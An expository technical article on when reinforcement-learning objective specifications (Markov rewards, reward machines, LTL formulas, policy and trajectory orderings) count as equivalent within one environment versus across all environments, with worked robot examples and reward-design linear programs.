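# Equivalence of task specifications in one environment and across all environments

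## What is a task specification, and when is it met?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to do well on an objective in some environment, and a designer has to write that objective down. The designer usually writes it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Other options include automata that switch the rewards as the agent makes progress, formulas of temporal logic, and rankings of the ways the agent could behave. Each of these languages for stating objectives is called a specification formalism. Researchers compare formalisms by asking whether every objective that can be stated in one has an equivalent in another. The answer can depend on whether the designer may write a new translation for each environment or must find one that works whatever the environment's dynamics. It also depends on which of several possible definitions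 of "equivalent" is used.

### An environment and its policies

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over initial states, and transition dynamics T(s' | s, a), which give the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) exclude the objective from the environment so that they can hold the environment fixed and vary how the objective is stated.

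Suppose a delivery robot is at the side of a road. There are three states: the kerb, the far side and the ditch. Every run starts at the kerb, where the robot can wait, cross or swerve. Waiting leaves it at the kerb. Crossing takes it to the far side with probability 0.8 and into the ditch with probability 0.2. Swerving always puts it in the ditch. Once the robot reaches the far side or the ditch, it stays there whatever it does.

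A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary because these probabilities depend only on the current state. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. Only the choice at the kerb has any effect here, so there are effectively three deterministic policies: cross, wait and swerve. Randomised policies mix these three. A trajectory, or run, is the infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that results when the robot follows a policy.

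A Markov reward is a function R(s, a, s') of the latest transition alone; nothing earlier in the run affects it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends on the far side, 0 for each step that ends at the kerb and −1 for each step that ends in the ditch. Call this the plain reward. The discounted return of a run adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

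The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a run that gets across on the first step has return 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a run that lands in the ditch on the first step has return −10. The value J of a policy is its expected return. Crossing therefore has value 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, waiting has value 0, and swerving has value −10.

An alternative is the limit-average reward, the long-run average reward per step. It gives crossing 0.6, waiting 0 and swerving −1, the same order as before. The two scores treat delay differently. A robot that crosses with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise waits, still has a limit average of 0.6, because a finite delay doesn't change the long-run average. Its discounted value falls to about 3.2.

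Many textbooks let the reward depend only on the state s and action a. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is harmless in one environment because replacing R(s, a, s') with its average over next states s' leaves every policy's value unchanged. But that average depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so comparing rewards across different dynamics requires keeping s' in the definition.

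### Reward machines and temporal logic

A Markov reward is poorly suited to a sensible road-crossing rule such as "wait a step before crossing". The transition from the kerb to the far side is the same whether or not the robot waited first, so it must receive the same reward in both cases.

Reward machines add the missing memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of machine states with a starting state u₀, possibly some terminal states, and two functions. One function determines the next machine state from the labelled events that have just occurred ("far side", "ditch"). The other assigns each machine state a Markov reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state. Two machine states are enough for the roadside rule. In u₀ every transition gives a reward of 0, and the machine moves to u₁ the first time a step ends at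 the kerb. In u₁ a transition from the kerb to the far side gives 1 and every other transition gives 0. A robot that crosses at once therefore gets no reward, while one that waits once and then crosses has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The rewards now depend on history, but only through the machine state. If the agent's policy takes both the environment state and the machine state as input, the reward is Markov over those pairs, and standard learning algorithms apply. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) relies on the same step, with a slightly different definition that attaches a number to each transition between machine states. Any Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, so it cannot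 keep an unbounded count of visits to a state.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) drops numbers on steps altogether. An LTL formula is true or false of an entire infinite run. It combines basic statements, such as "the robot is in the ditch", with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or") and four operators about time:

- ○φ, "next": φ holds one step later. ○kerb is true of a run in which the robot is still at the kerb after its first action.
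- □φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. □¬ditch is true of a run that never enters the ditch.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. ◇far is true of a run that reaches the far side, however late.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. kerb U far is true of a run that stays at the kerb and then gets across.

Subramani and colleagues use individual transitions as the basic statements. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses labels on states instead, so a formula about ditches makes sense in any environment with something labelled a ditch.

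A policy's score under a formula is the probability that a run under the policy satisfies the formula. Under □¬ditch, waiting scores 1, crossing 0.8 and swerving 0, so waiting is the best policy. Under ◇far, crossing scores 0.8, and waiting and swerving both score 0.

The roadside rule becomes ○kerb ∧ ◇far. A stationary policy that crosses with probability q at each step, and otherwise waits, satisfies this formula with probability (1 − q) × 0.8. That probability approaches 0.8 as q shrinks, but at q = 0 the robot never crosses and the probability is 0, so no stationary policy is best. A policy that can depend on whether the robot has already waited can achieve 0.8. Alur and colleagues allow policies that depend on the whole run so far, whereas Subramani and colleagues admit only stationary ones, because common algorithms such as Q-learning look for those. Any claim that two specifications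 agree is therefore relative to a class of policies.

### The task and the signal

It is tempting to say that the reward function simply is the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, pull the two apart with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind. Bob, a learning agent, maximises whatever reward he receives. What counts as a task is one question, and which signal Alice can use to convey it to Bob is another. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer to the question about signals, which makes it possible to ask whether a reward function gets a given task right. (Some tasks, they prove, have no Markov reward at all.)

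They also argue that the usual task descriptions specify too little. In a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Similarly, in the roadside example, "get across" doesn't rank waiting against swerving.

Abel and colleagues let Alice state her task in one of three richer forms. She can give a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ordering of the deterministic policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. In the policy ordering, she can leave pairs of policies unranked if she has no view about them. A reward function realises the task in an environment when the start-state values it gives to policies, or the returns it gives to trajectories, satisfy every constraint Alice has set.

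"Obey" has two readings when the task is a set of acceptable policies. Say Alice accepts crossing and waiting but rejects swerving. Under the plain reward, crossing has a value of 6, waiting 0 and swerving −10. This satisfies the looser reading, under which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. On the stricter reading, which Abel and colleagues take as standard, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value. Alice can arrange this by changing the ditch penalty from −1 to −4 per step. Crossing then has a value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, the same as waiting, and swerving has a value of −40.

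None of this concerns how fast Bob learns. Rewards can also provide hints that speed up learning, but Abel and colleagues deliberately set that role aside. They treat the discount factor as part of the environment, whereas Subramani and colleagues treat it as part of the objective. The second usage fits better with an environment that contains no objective.

The signal can be something other than a reward, and the task can start out as something other than a ranking. Alur and colleagues typically express the task as a temporal-logic formula, but the learning algorithm needs a reward in its place.

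### Three standards of matching

When the task is itself a specification, matching means that two specifications agree in an environment. The literature uses three standards of agreement: the specifications have the same optimal policies, the same ordering of all policies (including ties), or the same ordering of trajectories.

The table sets the plain reward beside two variants. All three pay according to where a step ends, with γ = 0.9.

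| Reward | Far side | Kerb | Ditch | Value of crossing | Value of waiting | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| No-idling | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 | −10 | 0 |
| Steep | 1 | 0 | −10 | −12 | 0 | −100 |

The plain and no-idling rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to cross, so a perfectly trained robot behaves identically under both. But the plain reward ranks waiting above swerving into the ditch, while the no-idling reward ranks them the other way round. The two rewards therefore meet the standard of same optimal policies but fail the standard of same policy ordering. The reverse cannot happen because, as Skalse and Abate observe, two rewards that order all policies alike must also agree on which ones are best.

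The disagreement matters when training stops short of an optimal policy, because the two rewards push the agent in different directions among the lesser policies. Subramani and colleagues give this as a main reason for comparing formalisms by policy orderings, because finding an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible in practice, and a specification with the right ordering is then more likely to give a useful training signal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The true worth of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is 1, 1.5 and 3, and the designer simplifies this to 1, 1 and 1. Cleaning all three rooms scores highest under both rewards. But cleaning the kitchen alone is truly worth more (3) than cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2.5), while the simplified reward gives the kitchen 1 and the pair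 2. A robot that can't clean all three rooms may well clean the attic and bedroom when the kitchen alone would be worth more.

Still, the ordering standard is demanding. Two specifications can fail it because they rank just two policies differently, even if both policies are so bad that no training run would produce them. A designer who is confident of reaching the optimum only needs the specifications to agree on which policies are optimal.

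When an environment involves chance, two rewards can order all trajectories identically and still have different optimal policies, even though comparing individual runs seems like a stricter test still. The plain and steep rewards both rank reaching the far side sooner as best, then reaching it later, then waiting forever, then falling in the ditch late, then falling in early. Yet the robot should cross under the plain reward and stay where it is under the steep one, because the steep reward makes a 20 per cent chance of the ditch outweigh an 80 per cent chance of the far side. The ordering does not record how much worse one run is than another, which is needed to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same point about learning rewards from error-free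 comparisons of trajectories: in stochastic environments, the order alone is not enough to determine an optimal policy. If the dynamics involve no chance and the start is fixed, each deterministic policy produces a single run, so the ordering of runs determines the ordering of those policies.

Agreement on policies does not guarantee agreement on runs either. For example, we can change the plain reward only at the moment a crossing ends, subtracting 5 if the robot arrives on the far side and adding 20 if it lands in the ditch. The changes cancel on average, since 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0, so every policy keeps its value. But an immediate crossing now has return 5 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, so the failed run ranks above the successful one. The changes cancel only because crossing succeeds with probability 0.8. If that probability were 0.4, the value of crossing would be −2 under the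 plain reward, which is worse than waiting, and 8 under the altered one.

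## How does equivalence in one environment differ from equivalence in all?

The plain and altered rewards agree when crossing succeeds with probability 0.8 and disagree when it succeeds with probability 0.4. Whether they are equivalent therefore depends on which environments we consider.

The same is true of whole formalisms. Suppose a designer has a specification φ in one formalism and wants a matching specification ψ in another. Hold the states, actions and initial-state distribution fixed, and let the transition dynamics T vary. The designer could be asking for either of two things:

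- Environment-relative equivalence: for every T, there is a ψ that agrees with φ under T.
- Environment-independent equivalence: there is a ψ that agrees with φ under every T.

Environment-relative equivalence has the form ∀T ∃ψ, so ψ may change with T. Environment-independent equivalence has the form ∃ψ ∀T, which requires the same ψ to work for every T and therefore implies the environment-relative kind. Two formalisms are fully equivalent only if translation is possible in both directions.

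Any of the three standards of agreement can go with either order of the quantifiers, and published definitions often differ in both respects.

### Matching each environment separately

Subramani and colleagues write Ord_X(E) for the set of all policy orderings that formalism X can produce in environment E. If X is Markov rewards, we can imagine going through every reward function and every discount factor, noting how each combination ranks the policies in E, and collecting the rankings. X expresses Y if

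Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E.

This definition is environment-relative, even though the words "every environment" make it sound environment-independent. Ord_X(E) contains only rankings, with no record of which specification produced which. To check the condition, we fix an environment, take a ranking that Y produces there, and look for any specification in X that produces the same ranking. Because "there is a specification" comes after "for every environment", the matching specification can differ between environments. Subramani and colleagues base their comparison of 17 formalisms on this definition, so their comparison is also environment-relative.

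A variation on the delivery robot shows how much the two notions can differ. At the kerb, the robot now chooses whether to carry its parcel or leave it behind. Either way, it sets off across the road, reaches the far side with probability p or lands in the ditch with probability 1 − p, and stays where it ends up. The states record where the robot is but not whether it has the parcel. The designer gives a reward of 1 if the robot carries the parcel to the far side, −1 if it carries the parcel into the ditch, and 0 if it leaves the parcel behind. Carrying the parcel is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the robot should carry it whenever p is above one half.

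Now compare two formalisms: rewards R(s, a, s'), which can depend on where a step ends, and rewards R(s, a), which cannot. In any single environment they are equally expressive. As before, the designer can replace R(s, a, s') with its average over next states,

R̄(s, a) = Σ T(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s'), summing over s',

and every policy keeps its value. On a dry road with p = 0.8, this means paying 0.6 for carrying the parcel. On an icy road with p = 0.3, it means paying −0.4. Each version is a perfect match on its own road. In the other direction, any R(s, a) is already an R(s, a, s') that takes the same value for every s'.

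No single R(s, a) works on both roads, though, whatever the discount factor. On a given road, both actions have the same chance of leading to the far side, so the robot's expected reward after the first step doesn't depend on which action it chose. The better action therefore depends only on whether R(kerb, carry) or R(kerb, leave) is larger. R(kerb, carry) would have to be larger on the dry road and smaller on the icy one.

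*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explicitly defines equivalence within one environment. It considers agents with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their values under all of them. A single reward function is equivalent to such a rule only if it ranks policies in the same order when the states, actions, transition function, initial-state distribution and discount factor are the same.

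One of Skalse and Abate's rules is to maximise one reward subject to a threshold on another. For example, a robot should make as many deliveries as it can, provided its safety score reaches some minimum, and policies below the minimum are ranked by safety. If no policy in an environment reaches the minimum, the safety reward matches the rule, because the rule ranks policies by safety alone. If every policy reaches it, the delivery reward matches the rule. If some policies exceed the minimum and others fall short, they prove that no Markov reward matches the rule, unless the two rewards order policies alike. The environment's dynamics therefore determine whether any reward matches the rule, and which one.

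### One specification for all dynamics

A designer can average over next states only if the transition probabilities are available. Abel and colleagues allow the designer, Alice, to know every detail of the environment, while Bob has to learn by interacting with it. But in many applications nobody knows the probabilities beforehand. Alur and colleagues describe the usual situation in reinforcement learning, where the learner knows only the states, the actions and the initial state, and has access to a simulator or the real robot. The learner can reset the system to the initial state, or take one step and observe the next state.

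Their definition of an optimality-preserving translation fits this situation. It is a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the initial state s₀, a labelling L of the states and a specification φ, and returns a specification φ′ such that

Π_opt(φ′, T) ⊆ Π_opt(φ, T) for every transition function T,

where Π_opt(φ, T) is the set of policies that are optimal for φ under T. The transition function is missing from the inputs, so the designer must settle on φ′ before T is known, and φ′ then has to work for all T. This is the order ∃ψ ∀T. The averaging formula doesn't qualify because T appears in it.

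However, Alur and colleagues require less agreement than Subramani and colleagues do. Any policy that is optimal under the translated reward must also be optimal for the original task, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose the task is to get the robot across, with or without the parcel, so that carrying the parcel and leaving it are equally good. A translated reward that pays extra for carrying still passes, because carrying is also optimal for the original task. It does not preserve the ordering of policies, though, because it breaks the tie. A translation can therefore meet the definition of Alur and colleagues without meeting that of Subramani and colleagues, and the reverse is also possible. The parcel rewards fail even the more lenient test of agreement, because carrying is the only optimal choice on the dry road and leaving is the only optimal choice on the icy one.

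The order of the quantifiers has also caused trouble in practical methods. Many researchers turn temporal-logic formulas into discounted rewards and leave the discount factor as a parameter. According to Alur and colleagues, some of these methods have been proved correct for some discount factor, but provide no way to compute it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) adds that choosing a suitable discount factor requires knowing the exact transition probabilities. These proofs show that each environment has a discount factor that works, but a designer who has to fix the discount factor before seeing the environment needs a proof that a single one works in every environment.

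### Labels, and what a translation may know

An optimality-preserving translation is still given the states and actions. We can withhold those too, but then an ordinary reward is of no use, because R(s, a, s') is in effect a table indexed by the states of one environment and has no meaning in an environment with different states.

Alur and colleagues avoid this problem by using abstract specifications. The designer first fixes a vocabulary of propositions, such as "kerb", "far" and "ditch". Each environment has a labelling function L, which gives the set of propositions that are true in each state. A run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … becomes the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), …, and an abstract specification depends only on this sequence.

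Reward machines also have an abstract version. When the environment moves to state s', the reward and next state of a machine in state u depend only on u and the label L(s'). The same machine can therefore be used on a new map without changes, as long as the new map has labels.

In exchange, the designer cannot specify anything that the labels leave out. On the parcel road, a robot that carries the parcel and a robot that leaves it produce the same sequences of state labels, so no abstract specification over those labels can rank carrying the parcel above leaving it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* attaches labels to transitions rather than states, which solves this particular problem because the designer can label the transition (kerb, carry, far) as "delivered" but not (kerb, leave, far).

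Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give a general test for when labels, or any other summary of a run, carry enough information. They describe a run by its complete trace, which lists the state, action and observation at every step, and they define a task as a set K of complete traces. A function c then throws some of the information away, for instance by keeping only the states. The task is well-posed under c if

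c⁻¹(c(K)) = K,

which means that no trace outside the task looks the same, after the discarding, as a trace inside it. One of their examples, returning to a goal region again and again, passes when c keeps only the states. "Carry the parcel across" fails, because the action that distinguishes success from failure is gone.

With labels in place, we can sort translations by how much they may know.

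| What the translation may use | Where the resulting specification must work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions, initial state, labels and transition probabilities | One environment | The definition of expressivity in Subramani and colleagues |
| States, actions, initial state and labels | Every transition function on those states and actions | Optimality-preserving translations in Alur and colleagues |
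| The vocabulary of labels only | Every environment with labels from that vocabulary | Abstract reward machines in Alur and colleagues |

For a given standard of agreement, if we can translate a specification with less information about the environment, we can also translate it with more, because we can ignore the extra. For example, suppose an abstract reward machine works in every labelled environment. Once we know the states and their labels, we can rewrite it as an ordinary reward machine by looking up each state's label. The result works for every transition function on those states, including the actual one.

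The converse can fail at both steps. The parcel road is an example of failure when the translation loses the transition probabilities. Each road has a matching R(s, a), but no single R(s, a) matches on both.

The formula □◇b, "b is true infinitely often", is the standard example of what can be lost when the states and actions are unknown. Alur and colleagues proved that no single abstract reward machine with limit-average rewards preserves optimality for this formula in every labelled environment. They left open whether a translation could succeed if it could use the states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that one can, for all LTL formulas and for the broader class of ω-regular conditions, which are the conditions on infinite runs that finite automata can check. The two results are compatible. If the designer knows the states and actions, there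 are finitely many conceivable transitions, so a reward machine can have enough memory to record which have occurred. A designer who knows only the labels has to fix the machine's memory without knowing how big the environment will be.

Partial knowledge of the dynamics can also help. The same paper considers a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The reward machine can then be about the same size as the automaton that checks the condition. Without that knowledge, the paper's general construction gives a machine of exponential size. Designers may well have this kind of knowledge in practice, since an engineer can often say that a robot might slip into the ditch but not how often.

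Impossibility results carry over in the other direction, from one environment to all. If no match exists when the designer knows everything about one environment, none exists when the designer knows less. In an example from the same paper, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back, and the environment is deterministic. A car that does this correctly eventually stays put forever, so its limit-average reward is the reward for staying put. But a car that never visits the station gets the same average. Any Markov reward that makes one visit optimal under the limit average therefore also makes never visiting optimal, even if the designer knows the dynamics perfectly.

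### Two meanings of "the same task"

Environment-independence requires φ to stay the same when the dynamics change. But when people say that a robot has the same task in a new environment, they may mean either that the same policies remain acceptable or that the same outcomes remain desirable. If they mean the same outcomes, the acceptable policies may have to change.

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and has two actions, left and right. In the first building, left leads to the goal and right leads to a dead end. In the second building, the effects are swapped, but the states and actions have the same names.

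If the designer states the task as a set of acceptable policies, as Abel and colleagues do, the set contains only "go left". The second building has the same states and actions, so the set still applies there, but a robot that follows it walks into the dead end. If the designer instead states the task as "reach the goal", the required outcome is the same in both buildings, and the acceptable policy in the second becomes "go right".

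Markov rewards can express either meaning. A reward of 1 for choosing left in the corridor favours left in both buildings. A reward of 1 for arriving at the goal favours left in the first building and right in the second. The two rewards rank all policies identically in the first building, so a designer who tests them only there will see no difference.

Neither meaning is always right. If the effects are swapped because a technician wired the motors backwards, the designer surely wants the robot to reach the goal. But if the two actions are "ask permission" and "go ahead", the designer may want the robot to keep asking even in a building where asking doesn't help it reach the goal.

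A task that consists of a single deterministic policy is easy to carry over to other environments if the policy should stay the same. The designer can give a reward of 1 when the robot does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate consider expressing such tasks rather trivial, which is partly why they study policy orderings instead.

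Fixing a whole policy ordering is more demanding. Subramani and colleagues include direct policy orderings among their formalisms, and in any single environment these can express every other formalism by definition. But no fixed policy ordering can match the simple reward for reaching the goal across the two buildings, because that reward ranks left above right in one building and below it in the other. Policy orderings can therefore express "reach the goal" in each building separately, but no single ordering expresses it in both.

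A task specified as an ordering of trajectories may not carry over from one environment to another. In the first building, the robot can go left and reach the goal or go right and reach the dead end. In the second, left leads to the dead end and right leads to the goal, so the two buildings have no possible runs in common. If Alice ranks only the runs possible in the first building, her ordering ranks none of the runs possible in the second. To carry the task over, she also has to rank runs that are impossible in the first building.

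Sakçak and colleagues deliberately spare designers this work. In their framework, a specification describes a set of traces, and the robot's task consists of the traces in that set that its transition system allows, so anything the specification implies about impossible traces has no effect. That is sensible for one environment, but two different specifications can define the same task by accident. On a road with no ditch, "leave the kerb" and "reach the far side" are true of the same traces. If there is a ditch beside the road, a robot that falls into it has left the kerb without reaching the far side, so it satisfies only the first specification.

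## How is a Markov reward built for one known environment?

A designer who knows an environment's transition probabilities can work out the best policies for a task before writing any reward. The reward then only has to make those policies optimal.

### Rewarding the optimal actions

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, do this with just two numbers. For each state s, the designer chooses a non-empty set o(s) of actions that should count as optimal there. The reward is

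R(s, a) = 0 if a is in o(s), and −1 otherwise.

A policy has value 0 if it always picks from o(s), and a negative value if it has any chance of picking another action in a state it visits.

For the delivery robot at the roadside, where crossing succeeds with probability 0.8, the designer sets o(kerb) = {cross} and allows every action in the other two states. Crossing then has value 0, even if the robot lands in the ditch, because the reward depends only on its choices. Waiting has value −10 because the robot loses 1 at every step. Swerving has value −1 because the robot makes only one wrong choice. This reward gives the right optimal policy, but unlike the plain reward, it ranks swerving above waiting.

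The formula contains no transition probabilities, but the designer needs them to choose o(s). To match the plain reward, o(kerb) should be {cross} if crossing succeeds with probability 0.8, but {wait} if it succeeds with probability 0.4.

Once the designer has solved the environment, matching optimal policies is nearly trivial. Suppose the original specification, in whatever formalism, has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The designer finds one such policy and lets o(s) contain only the action it takes in s. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward takes the same actions in every state it visits, so it produces the same runs and is also optimal for the original specification. This is the one-way agreement that Alur and colleagues require, but the designer here uses knowledge of the environment that is unavailable under their definition. The method does not work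 for the rule "wait a step before crossing", because no stationary policy is optimal for it.

Skalse and Abate apply the same idea to what they call modal tasks, where the reward depends on what is possible in the environment. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the robot can return to the start and penalise it for entering any other state. They object that making this list is laborious, and that much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

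Making a particular set of policies optimal, and no others, is harder. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can do this if and only if there is a set of actions o(s) for each state s such that the chosen policies are all those that only take actions from o(s) in each state s. The reward of 0 and −1 proves the "if" part. The "only if" part holds because the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is the same for every optimal policy. The agent can therefore take any of the highest-valued actions in s, whichever optimal actions it takes in other states. So if two policies are optimal, any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest is also optimal.

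The task "always go in the same direction" fails this condition. On a grid of nine cells, it has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If all four are optimal in every cell, then o(s) contains all four directions for every cell s, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are optimal.

Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. It starts in the bottom-left corner. In the cell above, the clockwise policy goes up and the counterclockwise policy goes down. A reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to go up from the corner, come back down, and repeat this forever. The right action depends on which way the robot was going, but the state records only its position. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that designers can treat such a failure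 as a sign that the states leave out something the task needs. Here, adding the direction of travel to the state would solve the problem.

Markov rewards also cannot make a randomised policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

Unvisited states cause a further difficulty. Abel and colleagues judge policies by their value from the start state. If an acceptable policy never visits a state s, changing its action in s doesn't affect this value, so the changed policy ties with the original even if the designer finds the change unacceptable. Skalse and Abate's condition is exact if a policy must be optimal from every state, or if every policy reaches every state.

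### From acceptable policies to linear constraints

The algorithm of Abel and colleagues takes an environment and a list of acceptable deterministic policies. It returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal, or reports that no such reward exists.

Suppose a robot starts in a street and has to get to a yard. In each place it can use fast mode or quiet mode. From the street, fast mode always gets it to the yard in one step, while quiet mode gets it there with probability 1/3 at each step. The robot stays in the yard once it arrives, whichever mode it uses. The discount factor is 0.9. We number the modes 1 for fast and 2 for quiet, and write π₁₂ for the policy that uses fast mode in the street and quiet mode in the yard. The other policies are π₁₁, π₂₁ and π₂₂.

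Alice wants the robot to be quiet in the yard and doesn't mind what it does in the street. Her acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₂.

**Visitation vectors.** The algorithm needs to know how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This step uses the transition probabilities. In fast mode, the robot spends one step in the street and the rest in the yard, which gives 1 for the street and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the yard. In quiet mode, the robot stays in the street with probability 2/3 at each step. Each term in the street's sum is therefore 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 times the previous one, so the street gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 and the yard gets the remaining 7.5.

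| Policy | Street, fast | Street, quiet | Yard, fast | Yard, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| π₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| π₂₁ | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| π₂₂ | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

To get a policy's value, we multiply each entry in its row by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results. For example, V₁₂ = R(street, fast) + 9R(yard, quiet). The table's entries are known, so each requirement on values is a linear equation or inequality in the rewards.

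**The fringe.** Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy would usually take too long. With 20 states and four actions there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, which is more than a trillion. The algorithm instead uses only the fringe, which contains the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. Finding it requires no transition probabilities. Changing π₁₂ in the yard gives π₁₁, and changing π₂₂ in the yard gives π₂₁, so the fringe here is {π₁₁, π₂₁}. In general, each acceptable policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, or 60 in the larger example. (Abel and colleagues give a bound of |A| fringe policies for each acceptable one, which omits the number of states, but the correct number is still small enough for their argument.)

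The fringe is enough because an agent can move from any policy to any fully optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. If every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy, such a path from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because its value would fall as soon as it entered the fringe. The fully optimal policy is therefore acceptable. On a path to it from any unacceptable policy, the last unacceptable policy is in the fringe and is worth at least as much as the starting policy. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, and so beats the starting policy too.

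**Constraints and margin.** All acceptable policies must have equal value, and must beat each fringe policy by at least a margin ε. In the example, V₁₂ = V₂₂ means

R(street, fast) + 9R(yard, quiet) = 2.5R(street, quiet) + 7.5R(yard, quiet).

The comparisons with π₁₁ and π₂₁ become

ε ≤ 9[R(yard, quiet) − R(yard, fast)]
ε ≤ 7.5[R(yard, quiet) − R(yard, fast)].

The coefficients come from the visitation vectors, so the transition probabilities affect every constraint.

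A linear program then finds the rewards that maximize ε. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards. If it is zero, no reward works. Without the margin, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy all the constraints because every policy would tie.

As Abel and colleagues write the program, nothing limits the size of the rewards, so doubling them all would double ε without end. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, keep rewards between −1 and 1 in a related linear program for a single target policy. The transition probabilities enter their constraints in a similar way. With the same limits, the largest possible ε for Alice's task is 15, which requires a reward of 1 for quiet mode in the yard and −1 for fast mode there. The street rewards still have some freedom, and these two solutions both reach the maximum:

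| Solution | Street, fast | Street, quiet | Yard, fast | Yard, quiet | V₁₂ and V₂₂ | V₁₁ | V₂₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 10 | −8 | −5 |
| B | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | 8 | −10 | −7 |

Solution A is the optimal-action reward on a different scale, giving 1 for each acceptable choice and −1 for the unacceptable one. Solution B penalises fast mode in the street just enough to cancel the advantage of arriving sooner. If quiet mode also reached the yard in one step, the acceptable policies would still tie under A, at 10. Under B, π₂₂ would be worth 9.2 and π₁₂ would be worth 8, so π₁₂ would no longer be optimal. Nothing in the linear program favours A, because the program includes only one set of transition probabilities.

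### Orderings and computing time

For a set of acceptable policies, the designer can often use a shortcut. If every policy reaches every state, the designer can list the actions that acceptable policies take in each state and check whether every combination of those actions is acceptable. The optimal-action reward works if they all are; otherwise, no reward works.

Finding rewards for an ordering of policies generally requires a linear program, because the rewards must also rank the suboptimal policies correctly. Abel and colleagues compute a visitation vector for each ranked policy and add a constraint for each comparison. Suppose Alice ranks π₁₂ first, then π₂₂, π₂₁ and π₁₁. She wants the robot to reach the yard early if it will be quiet there and late if it won't. With rewards between −1 and 1, the smallest gap in value between neighbours in the ranking can be at most 1.5. Alice can achieve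 this with a reward of 1 for quiet mode in the yard, −1 for fast mode in the yard, and 0 in the street. The policies' values are then 9, 7.5, −7.5 and −9, from best to worst.

Now suppose roadworks slow fast mode down, so that it also reaches the yard with probability 1/3 at each step. Every policy then spends 2.5 discounted steps in the street and 7.5 in the yard. Switching from fast to quiet mode in the street changes the value by 2.5[R(street, quiet) − R(street, fast)], whatever the robot does in the yard. So if π₁₂ beats π₂₂, then π₁₁ must also beat π₂₁, which contradicts Alice's ranking. No Markov reward now produces her ranking, even though the states, actions and ranking are unchanged.

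An ordering of trajectories is simpler to handle. Each trajectory's return is a fixed sum of discounted rewards, so the constraints contain no transition probabilities. The dynamics determine only which trajectories can happen and how often.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for all three kinds of task, a program of this sort takes polynomial time to find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Its computing time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. However, the input includes the task, and a full ranking of the deterministic policies has |A| to the power |S| entries. With 20 states and four actions, that is about a trillion entries, too many for a designer to write down.

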